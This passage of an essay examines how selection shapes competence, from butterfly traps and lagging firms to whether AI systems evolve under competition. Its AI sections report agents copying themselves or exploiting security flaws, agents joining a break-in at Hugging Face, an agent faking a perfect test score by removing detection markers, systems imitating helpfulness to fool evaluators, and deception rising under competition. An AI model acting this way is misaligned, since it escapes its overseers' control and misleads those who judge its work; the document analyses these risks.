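Selection can also continue inside a large culture. Hanson points to groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have many children and limit outside influence. A group that makes up 0.1% of a population and grows 3% a year faster than the rest would become the majority in about 230 years if its children stay. Its customs would have spread because they favour large families and keep members from leaving, whether or not they help people make good decisions about anything else.

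## What happens to selected competence when the environment changes

A trait that has served a population well for thousands of years can fail when conditions change, which is called mismatch. Many people eat too much sugar, for example, because a taste for it helped their ancestors when sugar was scarce. *Evolution of the polycrisis* notes that researchers mostly use "mismatch" for humans and "evolutionary traps" for other animals.

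The fifth premise of the selection argument, that the future resembles the past, can fail when the environment changes. The harm from this mismatch depends partly on how fast conditions change.

### The lag behind a moving target

Selection can follow a gradual change, but only with a lag. Suppose the best value of some trait rises by k each year, and being a distance d from that value lowers a firm's yearly growth by S × d². Suppose also that the trait follows a bell curve across firms with variance V, and that successors inherit it exactly. If the average firm is L behind the best value, the covariance of growth and trait is 2SVL, which by Price's equation is how far the average moves in a year.

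When the target starts to move, L is small, so the average moves more slowly than the target and falls further behind. Selection strengthens as L grows, until the average moves as fast as the target. At that point 2SVL = k, so

L = k / (2SV)

The lag grows with the speed of change and shrinks as heritable variation and the strength of selection increase. *Stability and response of polygenic traits to stabilizing selection and mutation* (de Vladar and Barton, 2014) gives the same formula and shows that it becomes inaccurate when a trait depends on a limited number of genes with unequal effects. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) proves that the lag stays bounded as long as the target's speed is bounded, even if the target doesn't move steadily.

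Suppose the trait is a firm's cash reserve, measured in months of spending. Reserves have a standard deviation of two months, and a firm two months away from the ideal grows one percentage point a year more slowly than a firm at the ideal. Then the variance V is 4, the strength of selection S is 0.0025, and the lag L is 50 times k, the yearly change in the ideal. The average firm's reserves would therefore suit the conditions of 50 years ago. If the ideal reserve rises by one month per decade, the average firm is five months short and grows about six percentage points a year more slowly than it would at the ideal.

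Lagging behind the environment lowers fitness by S × L², or k²/(4SV²), so doubling the speed of change quadruples the loss. Halving the strength of selection doubles the loss, because the population falls further behind before selection is strong enough to keep pace. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) calls weak selection a "slippery slope" for this reason. Very strong selection is also dangerous, since it penalises the ordinary variation that a population needs to adapt. For long-horizon skills, weak selection is the more likely problem.

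A population dies out if its environment changes faster than some critical speed. Kopp and Matuszewski note that this is usually because all its members, even the best adapted, are doing badly. They estimate that populations can rarely sustain a change of more than a tenth of a standard deviation per generation. If the same limit applied to firms that took 20 years to produce successors, an industry would need about 200 years to shift by one standard deviation.

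Faster breeding helps a population adapt when its environment changes. Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue from climate change*, give a formula for the fastest warming that a bird population can survive by evolving earlier laying dates. The formula and their estimates for each species imply that, other things equal, great tits could survive warming about 3.7 times as fast as common gulls could, because great tits have more heritable variation in laying date, faster population growth and shorter generations.

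The formula for the lag assumes that selection keeps getting stronger as the population falls behind. Garnier, Cotto and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to a changing environment*, found that if selection instead weakens far from the best value, the population reaches a tipping point and suddenly collapses. Firms could face a similar danger if their methods were so outdated that a small improvement no longer helped them survive.

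### Butterflies that choose the wrong plant

An evolutionary trap is a mismatch in which an animal chooses a harmful option because it relies on a cue that used to predict a good result. The cue is a proxy, like the paper counts that universities use to judge scientists. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* calls a trap "severe" if animals prefer the harmful option to a good one, and "equal-preference" if they choose both equally readily.

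Garlic mustard, a Eurasian plant that has invaded North American forests, is a severe trap for the West Virginia white butterfly. *Do Mothers Always Know Best?* (Davis and Cipollini, 2014) found that females laid significantly more eggs on it than on their native host, a toothwort, in the field and in the laboratory. The plant is toxic to the caterpillars, and none that ate it survived to pupate.

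Preference can also change with the season. Thiemann and Cipollini (2025), in *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap*, counted the eggs of a related butterfly, the falcate orangetip, in an Ohio forest. In mid-April the females preferred toothwort. A week later, when toothwort was past its peak and garlic mustard was in flower, they strongly preferred garlic mustard. Over the two dates combined, garlic mustard received more eggs than toothwort. In the laboratory, about 80% of caterpillars survived for two weeks on toothwort, while all 25 on garlic mustard died.

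Caterpillars that could choose between toothwort and garlic mustard almost always went to the toothwort. They can evidently tell the plants apart, but their mothers choose where they hatch. An adult lives for about a week and the eggs take up to a week to hatch, so a mother has little chance to learn from her mistake. Selection could still correct the mistake over generations. Thiemann and Cipollini cite evidence from a third species, the mustard white, whose caterpillars do better on garlic mustard in places where the plant has grown for longer, although most still die.

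In the second case, selection itself led the animals into the trap. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes an isolated population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies in a Nevada meadow where cattle ranching had introduced a European plantain. More caterpillars survived on the plantain than on the traditional host, so the butterflies evolved a preference for it, and eventually all of them laid their eggs on it.

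In 2005 the ranchers removed their cattle. Grass grew up around the plantain and shaded the caterpillars, which need warmth, and the population died out within about three years. The traditional host still grew in drier spots that the grass did not affect, so the population would have survived if some butterflies had kept using it. In 2013 and 2014, butterflies that fed only on the traditional host recolonised the meadow.

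Each step in the butterflies' shift towards the plantain increased their number of surviving offspring, the only measure of improvement available. They resemble an industry whose last cautious firms copied their faster-growing rivals before a crisis. In *A poison'd chalice tale*, Singer writes that these butterflies are evolutionary athletes but cannot evolve as fast as people can alter habitats.

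### How common are traps?

Many water insects find water by the polarised light it reflects (light whose waves vibrate mainly in one direction). *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* reports that this leads mayflies to lay their eggs on asphalt under bridge lamps. Artificial surfaces can attract the insects more than natural water does because they polarise 80% to 99% of the light they reflect, compared with 30% to 70% for water. Nothing in the insects' past penalised a preference for stronger polarisation than water produces. Cases like this don't show that animals usually fail in new surroundings.

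But Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, found that many insects ignored such a trap. They placed trays beside water at 20 sites in Mexico, and at each site only some of the species present visited them. Of the four most common visiting species, only one, a damselfly, seemed to prefer the strongly polarising green trays to plain steel ones, and the evidence was marginal. That species often perches on plants, so it may have been attracted to the green colour instead. Nearly all the visitors were male, so the experiment provides little evidence about where females lay their eggs.

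Dragonflies may also check other cues, such as temperature or the size of a pool. An animal that uses several cues is harder to trap, because all the cues would have to be wrong at once. Learning can also help, but *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that some traps give an animal only one chance to respond in its life, so it can't learn from them.

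### Why leading firms miss a change

Established firms can misread a new technology because they interpret it by rules that worked for the old one. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied the makers of machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Over several generations of these machines, the leading firm nearly always lost its lead when a new generation arrived. The new machines used much the same components as the old ones but changed how the components worked together, which Henderson and Clark call architectural innovation.

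Kasper Instruments, for example, was a leading maker of machines that pressed the pattern directly against the wafer. Later machines left a tiny gap between the two, and this gap had to be very precise. Kasper sold one of these machines but treated it as a modified version of its old one, and blamed customers' mistakes when it performed badly. When Kasper's engineers examined a better machine from Canon, they dismissed it as a copy of their own, overlooking the changes that let it control the gap.

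Henderson and Clark argue that a successful firm builds its knowledge of the product into its structure. Separate teams work on separate components, and they learn which information they need to exchange and which they can ignore. This saves time as long as the design is stable. Once the design changes, the teams ignore information that has become important.

Polaroid, which dominated instant photography, adapted its technology much better than its business. In *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000), Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti report that by 1989 Polaroid was devoting 42% of its research spending to digital imaging. By 1992 it had a prototype digital camera with much higher resolution than most rivals, but it did not sell one until 1996. Since the 1960s Polaroid had sold cameras cheaply and made its profit on film. Its senior managers believed customers would always want a printed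 picture and that a camera without film could not make enough money. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

Decades of profits had supported those beliefs. Engineers could find out within months whether a sensor worked, but managers had no comparable test of whether the film business would last.

Such histories may exaggerate the danger, since researchers tend to study striking failures. Tripsas earlier found that established makers of typesetting machines often survived a change of technology even when their new machines were inferior, because customers wanted typefaces that only those firms owned. The typefaces happened to keep their value, so the firms' survival is not good evidence that they foresaw the change.

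### Strategies that lose value as they spread

Competitors are part of a firm's environment, so a strategy can stop working because too many others have adopted it. In their study of the losses among mathematical trading funds in August 2007, Khandani and Lo tested a simple rule that each day buys the shares that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best. Before trading costs, the rule earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% a day in 2007. They attribute the decline partly to growing competition.

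A fund could maintain its returns by borrowing to place larger bets, but the borrowing also made the fund more fragile. Between 7 and 9 August 2007 the rule lost almost 7%. A fund that had borrowed to make its bets four times as large would have lost about a quarter of its capital. The rule regained most of the loss on 10 August, but funds that had already sold to limit their losses missed the recovery. The rule's earlier success had attracted competitors who reduced its returns, and the lower returns encouraged funds to borrow.

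Lo's broader theory is the adaptive markets hypothesis, which he explains in Nautilus' *To Become a Better Investor, Think Like Darwin* (2017). Standard theory holds that prices quickly and correctly reflect new information. Lo regards this as a special case that applies when conditions have been stable long enough for selection to take effect. He had expected markets to become steadily more efficient, but changed his mind because of long historical records. He compares an efficient market to the great white shark, which has hardly changed because its surroundings have not required it to.

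The hypothesis is plausible but hard to test. It can explain both efficient and inefficient periods, so it makes a firm prediction only if someone can measure in advance how unfamiliar conditions have become. Lo recommends that investors hold fewer shares when prices become unusually volatile, because shares have earned less than usual at such times. If most investors followed this rule, they would try to sell in the same falling market, and the past returns that support the rule would no longer be a reliable guide to future returns.

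### Can a general learner escape mismatch?

Selection could avoid much of this problem by producing general learners instead of fixed habits. A general learner can work out what a new situation requires even if its ancestors never faced it. Humans did not evolve to fly aircraft, prove theorems or operate on hearts, for example, but they have learned to do all three.

Selection can favour such flexibility. Plasticity is an organism's ability to develop or behave differently in different conditions, and learning is one form of it. The models that Kopp and Matuszewski review suggest that plasticity can greatly improve survival in a changing environment, and that predictable fluctuations can select for more of it. But strong plasticity increases the risk of extinction if the cues that guide it are unreliable, and a learner who responds readily to misleading evidence can do worse than one who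 never changes.

When people enter a new field, they mostly bring the ability to acquire skills, and the skills they already have often don't transfer. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could place about 16 pieces correctly from memory, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The master had learned the patterns of real games and did not have a better memory in general.

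Human successes in new fields also relied on a lot of feedback. NASA's first six Ranger Moon probes failed before the seventh sent back close-up pictures in 1964. Two crews then flew to the Moon and back before a third landed on it. Mathematicians don't need such trials, but they get feedback by checking each step of a proof. People in both fields could discover their errors without waiting for evolution or the final result.

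General learners can also create feedback where none exists. Engineers build wind tunnels and simulations, and actuaries compare thousands of past lives. This is an advantage over selection, which can only use results that occur, and it may be the best reason to think a general learner could handle some decisions that arise only once.

Nuclear weapons provide a test of how far competence can extend to untried conditions. The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 worked even though no one had exploded one of that design before. Its makers had tested the gun mechanism and measured how uranium behaved in smaller experiments, and they understood how the parts would interact. In 1954 a team with far more experience tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo. They expected it to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. They had assumed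 that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute little, and no earlier explosion had shown otherwise.

General reasoning can succeed on the first attempt when people can test the parts separately and know how they fit together. It is less reliable when the outcome depends on an interaction that no smaller test includes.

Social decisions often depend on interactions that are hard to rehearse. Polaroid could test a sensor in a laboratory, but it could not rehearse how customers and rivals would behave once digital cameras were cheap. Investors can study every past crash, yet Lo argues that many still react to a new one with the fight-or-flight response that helped their ancestors survive physical attacks. An opponent may also see the rehearsal and change its behaviour in response. An AI preparing for a first attempt to seize power would face this difficulty.

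## Whether AI systems undergo natural selection

Firms evolve poorly, if at all, because nobody can copy a firm accurately. An AI model, however, consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer can copy these without error and run thousands of copies at once. But selection also requires variation, which exact copying does not produce, so any new variation must come from another source. For now, people decide which variants to keep.

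### What varies and what gets copied

Selection could act on AI at several levels, from a single copy of a model to the company that trained it.

| Unit | What varies | What is copied | Who chooses | Length of a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a model's weights | Nothing, until someone retrains it | Every weight, exactly | Developers and users, who decide how many copies to run | As long as copying takes |
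| Model family | Data, training methods, size | Methods and data, sometimes weights | Developers, then customers | Months to a year |
| Prompt (written instructions) | Wording | The text, exactly | Users, engineers or automated search | One round of tests |
| Agent set-up (the software around a model) | Tools, memory, code | The code, exactly | Engineers or automated tests | One round of editing and testing |
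| Developer | Staff, money, strategy | Some habits, through departing staff | Investors, customers, governments | Years |

The figure for model families comes from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), which counts one cycle of training and deployment as a generation. Developers resemble the car makers and chip makers that Klepper studied in that employees leave to found new firms, as former OpenAI employees did with Anthropic, but there have been few generations of these firms.

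If all copies of a model are identical, the covariance in Price's equation is zero, even if some are copied more than others. Shutting down half of them therefore doesn't make the remaining half any better. Different prompts or memories can make copies behave differently, but those differences last only if someone copies the prompt or memory along with the model.

New variety in weights comes mainly from training. In Hodgson and Knudsen's terms, most training counts as learning, because it changes a single model. Selection happens when a developer trains several versions and keeps one, or when customers move from one model to another. Unlike most animals, the selected model can pass on everything it has learned, because its successors can start from the same weights.

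### The case for expecting selfish AI

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will tend to make advanced AI systems selfish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the differences. He argues that AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three. Selection usually produces organisms that protect themselves and gather resources, while altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it benefits relatives or when others return the favour. Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to arise for AI systems that far surpass humans. Such systems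 could also evolve much faster than animals because they can copy themselves quickly.

Lewontin's conditions are much weaker than Yudkowsky's list. They set no minimum for the size of an advantage, the accuracy of copying or the number of rounds. A population that meets them undergoes some selection, but that selection may be too weak to produce a complex trait such as a drive for power.

*Evolvable AI* (2026), a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, systems spread in an open environment and human control erodes. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple digital organisms. The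 danger could therefore arise before AI reaches human-level intelligence.

### Livestock or wild animals

Boudry and Friederich reply that AI is still domesticated. Dog breeders have long killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which satisfies Lewontin's conditions and has produced many docile and obedient breeds. What evolves depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because GPT-4's developer decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made altered copies of itself.

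A "domesticated" AI system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. But Boudry and Friederich argue that competition alone will not make AI systems selfish if developers and customers reject those that behave selfishly.

They also doubt that AI development is similar enough to biological evolution for the comparison to be useful, because engineers make large, planned changes instead of small random ones and borrow methods from rival lineages. The point about borrowing is weaker than it looks, since bacteria also pass genes between lineages, which has helped antibiotic resistance spread. Borrowing weakens selection among model families, but a training method can still spread through many of them, much as a routine can spread among firms.

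A system that knows how people will judge it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that evolution was supposed to explain. For evolution to produce selfishness, successive generations would have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and selecting against it. That is possible if developers can select only on behaviour they see. A habit of misleading testers could be selected because it happened to raise a system's scores, even if the system had no prior wish to survive.

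Boudry repeated the case for domestication in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a letter to the journal that had published *Evolvable AI*. In the letter, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but called the paper's view of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) gave three main answers in *Reply to Boudry*.

Even when people breed AI systems deliberately, selection can go wrong, because breeders test what a system does and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. To rule out with 95% confidence a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. They can run that many easily by copying the system, but the trials are informative only if they resemble the situations in which the system will later work.

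Usefulness also conflicts with control. A figure from the paper, reproduced in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, contrasts AI with livestock. Farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control their breeding, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it harder to control. This difference is the strongest objection to the livestock analogy.

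Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to copy themselves. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not result from evolution, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

A stray copy of an AI system could start an evolving population only if it obtained computing power, kept making copies, and passed on changes that affect how well those copies spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose turning the distinction between breeder and ecosystem into measurable thresholds. They would apply these to the whole system around a model, which makes sense because a model that cannot retrain itself could still pass on changes to its prompts, memory or code.

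### How much faster learners adapt

If AI systems can learn and search for improvements, selection may contribute little to how fast they adapt. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the speeds in a model much like Brennan and Lo's example of nesting on a hill or in a valley, where the best mix of two actions matches their chances of success. The chance that the first action succeeds changes permanently from 40% to 60%. Only one member in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new odds. The population can adapt in three ways:

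- **Darwinian.** Behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the well-adapted lineage has to outgrow the other.
- **Lamarckian.** The badly adapted lineage also learns. It closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation and passes the improvement on. (The name refers to the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired.)
- **Agent-directed.** Before learning, the badly adapted lineage also tries out variants of its behaviour. Each closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picks the best.

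Lo and Zhao measure how long each process takes to recover 99% of the growth that the population loses through its outdated behaviour. The averages are 145 generations for Darwinian adaptation, 22 for Lamarckian adaptation and 6.2 for agent-directed adaptation with one variant per generation. With ten variants per generation, the agent-directed average falls only to 3.9. Most of the Darwinian time passes while a rare lineage becomes common. Its growth advantage is about 8% per generation, so it needs about 114 generations to become as common as the dominant lineage.

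The ranking holds in the long run if learning is fast enough. If Δ is the well-adapted lineage's initial growth advantage and λ is the part of the gap that learning closes per generation, the condition is

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

Here the right-hand side is 7.8%, so learning at 10% satisfies the condition. Slower learning can still outweigh the Darwinian process over a shorter period, because that process starts from such a small share. At 5% per generation, learning alone would remove 99% of the loss in about 45 generations.

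These results assume that learning and search always move behaviour in the right direction, which is the hardest thing to ensure for long-horizon decisions. Lo and Zhao therefore also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The learning lineage approaches that target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and producing more variants speeds this up. Its measured performance keeps improving as it does so.

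Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the evaluator's mistake if some members already behave correctly, but smaller mistakes take longer to correct. Suppose the evaluator aims for 55% instead of 60%. Once the learners reach 55%, the correct lineage grows only about 0.5% faster per generation than they do, so it would take about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population.

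Real evaluators sometimes give high scores to AI agents that haven't solved the problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a project in which AI agents rewrite their own code, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that testers used to detect invented tool use, without fixing the underlying problem.

### Helping humans as insurance

In their paper on coevolution, Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could favour AI systems that help people, even if helping slows their growth. In their model, copies in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can stop all of them. Such failures occur with probability p in each AI generation. A helpful copy spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed copy spends everything on producing more copies. After a failure, humans restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one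 with probability 1 − s.

A general benefit to humanity does not favour the lineage that provides it, because rival lineages share the benefit, just as reckless banks gain when a cautious one prevents a panic. Helping has to bring a private advantage, and here that advantage is the better chance of restoration. If humans offer no other reward, the fastest-growing lineage has this share of helpful copies:

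f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k)/(2s − 1)

where k is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what humans can do for it. A negative result means that no copies help, and a result above 1 means that all do.

Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations and helping carries a 10% penalty. If humans restore only helpful copies and the lineage cannot restore itself, the best share of help is 20%. It falls to 15% if humans choose which copies to restore with 95% accuracy, and at 85% accuracy selection favours no help. Even with perfect accuracy, help disappears once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can.

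The mixture works as insurance only if copies act independently. If all copies in a lineage act alike in each generation, the lineage never has helpful and self-directed copies at the same time. Selection then favours either always helping or never helping, and in the example with 95% accuracy it favours never helping. Copies of one model can respond very similarly to the same situation, so assuming independence may be too optimistic.

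Adjustment can take a long time. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which developers first made AI systems mostly helpful and then lost control over their reproduction. The median time for the population to come close to the favoured share ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 150 to 2,200 years at three months to a year per generation. Over the first 50 generations after control ended, the helpful share of behaviour averaged at least 87% in every case, although the favoured shares were only 20%, 38% and 48%. Someone who measured helpfulness during that time could easily conclude that it was stable.

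Selection can act faster when humans restore helpful and self-directed copies equally. If helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% and failures are rare, the ratio of a fully helpful lineage to a fully self-directed one falls to 0.95^50, or about 0.077, of its starting value over 50 generations. A self-directed lineage that started at 1% of the population would then make up about 12%, and would reach half after about 90 generations. The simulated cases are slower because humans still favour helpful copies, which reduces the advantage of being less helpful, and because that advantage disappears as the population approaches the best mixture.

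While developers keep control, they can penalise selfish systems by letting them reproduce less. Severe penalties can backfire if evaluators misjudge some systems. In one example, genuine help reduces a system's reproduction by 10% and a convincing imitation of help reduces it by 15%. Evaluators never catch imitators and misjudge one in ten of the other systems. Genuine helpers grow fastest only if the penalty cuts reproduction by between 12% and 56%. With a weaker penalty, openly selfish systems grow fastest. With a penalty of 90%, imitators grow at 85% of the full rate and genuine helpers at 82%, because evaluators punish some genuine helpers by mistake.

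### AI systems that design their successors

Biological theory mostly assumes small, random mutations, but an AI system could design a successor very unlike itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces mutation with an endlessly branching tree of programs, in which each program designs its successors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give its descendants.

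Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a program can score well and still design poor successors. A lineage's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the geometric mean over generations of its members' average fitness. Suppose one program doubles in the first round but its descendants only maintain their numbers, while another does not grow in the first round but its descendants grow by half in every later round. The second lineage is ahead after three rounds. Selection over many generations can favour skill at designing successors, which is a kind of long-horizon competence. This does not happen if the humans in charge stop funding the second lineage after its poor start.

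Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of founding a line of exact copies. Software can easily meet the second condition. But if programs gain fitness by misleading human evaluators, evolution selects for deception as well as ability. This supports the earlier point that selection can produce deception without prior selfishness. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That could work for a well-defined computing task, but nobody has an objective test of thirty-year judgement that gives a result before the next model is due.

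### How far today's systems fit

Current AI systems vary, spread at different rates and inherit traits accurately, so some selection already takes place among them. Harris's assumption that humans allocate computing power largely holds. His assumption that AI systems design their successors only partly holds, because people still set the goals and approve the results. The model also ignores that AI systems can already communicate with each other and respond to human behaviour.

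Lo and Zhao's account of AI reproducing without human permission does not describe today's model families. Their assumption of shared failures is more realistic, since OpenAI, for example, ran about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. But nobody has good data on how often a failure could destroy a whole lineage. Developers also tend to restore a whole service, because it earns money, rather than only the copies that behaved well. This would be close to the untargeted case, in which selection does not favour helping.

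Human control is also incomplete. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in shows that developers cannot assume their agents will stay where they put them, though a break-in is reproduction only if the agents leave working copies behind.

There have also been few rounds of selection. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, so if a generation lasts three months to a year, the family is 8 to 32 generations old. Even with a steady advantage of 10% per generation, a variant needs about 46 generations to grow from 1% to half of a population. The rapid progress of these models must therefore come almost entirely from design and learning, with selection filtering the results.

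Prompts and agent set-ups can go through many more rounds of selection, because a test may take only minutes. But faster rounds don't make long-term results arrive any sooner. If developers replace a model within a year, they choose its successor before anyone can know whether its advice about the next thirty years was good.

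## Which traits competition among AI systems has favoured

Researchers have used prompts in experiments on selection among AI agents because prompts are quick to copy and test. Usage records now show which models customers adopt and abandon. Both kinds of evidence concern results that arrive within weeks or months.

### Two markets for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

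One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fine for errors but charged agents one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of randomly chosen agents.

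The researchers ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

No agent could have planned any of this, because none knew the rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds.

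The direction of each change followed from the payment rules. In the market that fined errors, agents broke even at 80% accuracy. In the market that charged for tokens, they broke even at 100 tokens per answer, however bad their answers were. Accuracy fell in the token market, even though nothing there penalised it directly, because agents that wrote out more of their working were right more often (a correlation of 0.82) and the charges drove out agents that wrote a lot. By the end, surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

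Selection may explain only part of the rise to 94% accuracy in the market with fines. Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, and although that rise was not statistically significant, it suggests that the model tended to add advice about working carefully whenever it rewrote a prompt. Such a mutation bias belongs to the transmission term of Price's equation, not the selection term. The bias probably contributed less in the market with fines than the neutral result implies, because that market had only about 18 rewrites per run, compared with about 50 in the neutral condition. The collapse in the market that charged for tokens is clearer evidence of selection, because it went against the bias.

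The fines changed how often agents used an ability they already had, and selection did not create a new skill in either market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could already do this arithmetic fairly reliably when it wrote out the steps, and 18 replacements in a population of 20 are less than one complete turnover.

Many real markets may resemble the one that charged for tokens. A customer who buys pension advice sees the price at once but may not discover an error for thirty years. Pilgrim and colleagues note that in some fields nobody can verify the answers, and in others nobody bothers to. Competition on cost could then make advice worse even if no customer wants that.

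### Winning over an audience

In two other experiments, competition encouraged dishonesty, but neither experiment removed losing agents and copied winning ones. One trained its models and the other let agents revise their own instructions, so both show learning under competitive pressure.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 readers simulated by another AI model chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In nine of ten cases, trained models produced more harmful content than untrained ones, despite instructions to stay truthful. One pitch claimed a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

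In the study, training raised the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, a 188.6% increase. The same training reduced the other model's share from 7.78% to 5.53%.

Competition did not always favour harmful content. In one case, the share of sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while the model's success with customers hardly changed, so some of the harm may have been a by-product of training. There is stronger evidence that training made the models' writing more appealing. Human readers preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

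In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. An AI client chose the winner based only on the bidders' public statements, and an AI auditor compared those statements with each bidder's true abilities. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once.

When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. Ying and colleagues conclude that competing agents drift towards deception. The share of deceptive statements rose in every model, but revision did not introduce deception. The agents told at least one falsehood in 84–94% of sessions before any revision and in 90–98% afterwards.

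Some agents received guidance to revise their instructions towards honesty, and one of these, Gemini, won every contract. The auditor still counted more than five false claims per session, which weakens this as evidence that competition favours honesty. Agents guided towards deception adapted better to unfamiliar scenarios.

In both experiments the contest ended before anyone could discover the lie, because the simulated customers never received the watch case and the client never found out whether the winning bidder could do the work. A real contractor who promises too much may lose the next contract. These results therefore show what competition rewards when a buyer chooses once, based only on what the competitors say. People who take advice about the distant future are usually in the same position.

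### How fast models gain and lose users

Competition among AI models moves much faster than competition among manufacturers. The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use hundreds of models and switch between them easily. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed 380 trillion tokens that passed through it between January 2024 and April 2026. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI usage, and its customers are more technical than most.

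Late in that period, only 35% of the ten most used models, measured by tokens, were still in the top ten 12 weeks later. Among developers the figure was 85%. A few developers also received a growing share of spending on models during the period. Competition was therefore replacing models much faster than it was replacing developers.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the ten leading models of December 2025 had about 60% of usage on OpenRouter, up from about 30% in September. None of them had existed in February. Their usage relative to all other models grew 3.5-fold in three months, or about 52% a month. By comparison, highly productive manufacturers outgrew the average firm by roughly 0.6 percentage points a year. The 52% overstates typical selection because these models were picked in hindsight for their success, but the difference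 in speed is still enormous.

Much of this turnover consists of developers replacing their own products. For example, Demirer and colleagues found that a new model in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took usage from earlier Sonnet models. The developer had decided what the successor would be like before customers moved to it.

Most users who try a developer's models soon leave. Borri and colleagues followed new accounts at five leading developers and found that 41% to 58% returned within 12 weeks, but only 6% to 13% were active in the twelfth week. Some groups of users stay longer. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) report in *State of AI* that about 40% of people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. They suggest that these models were the first to solve some problem, and that users then built their systems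 around the models. If so, a model can keep users because it came out at the right time, even after a better one appears.

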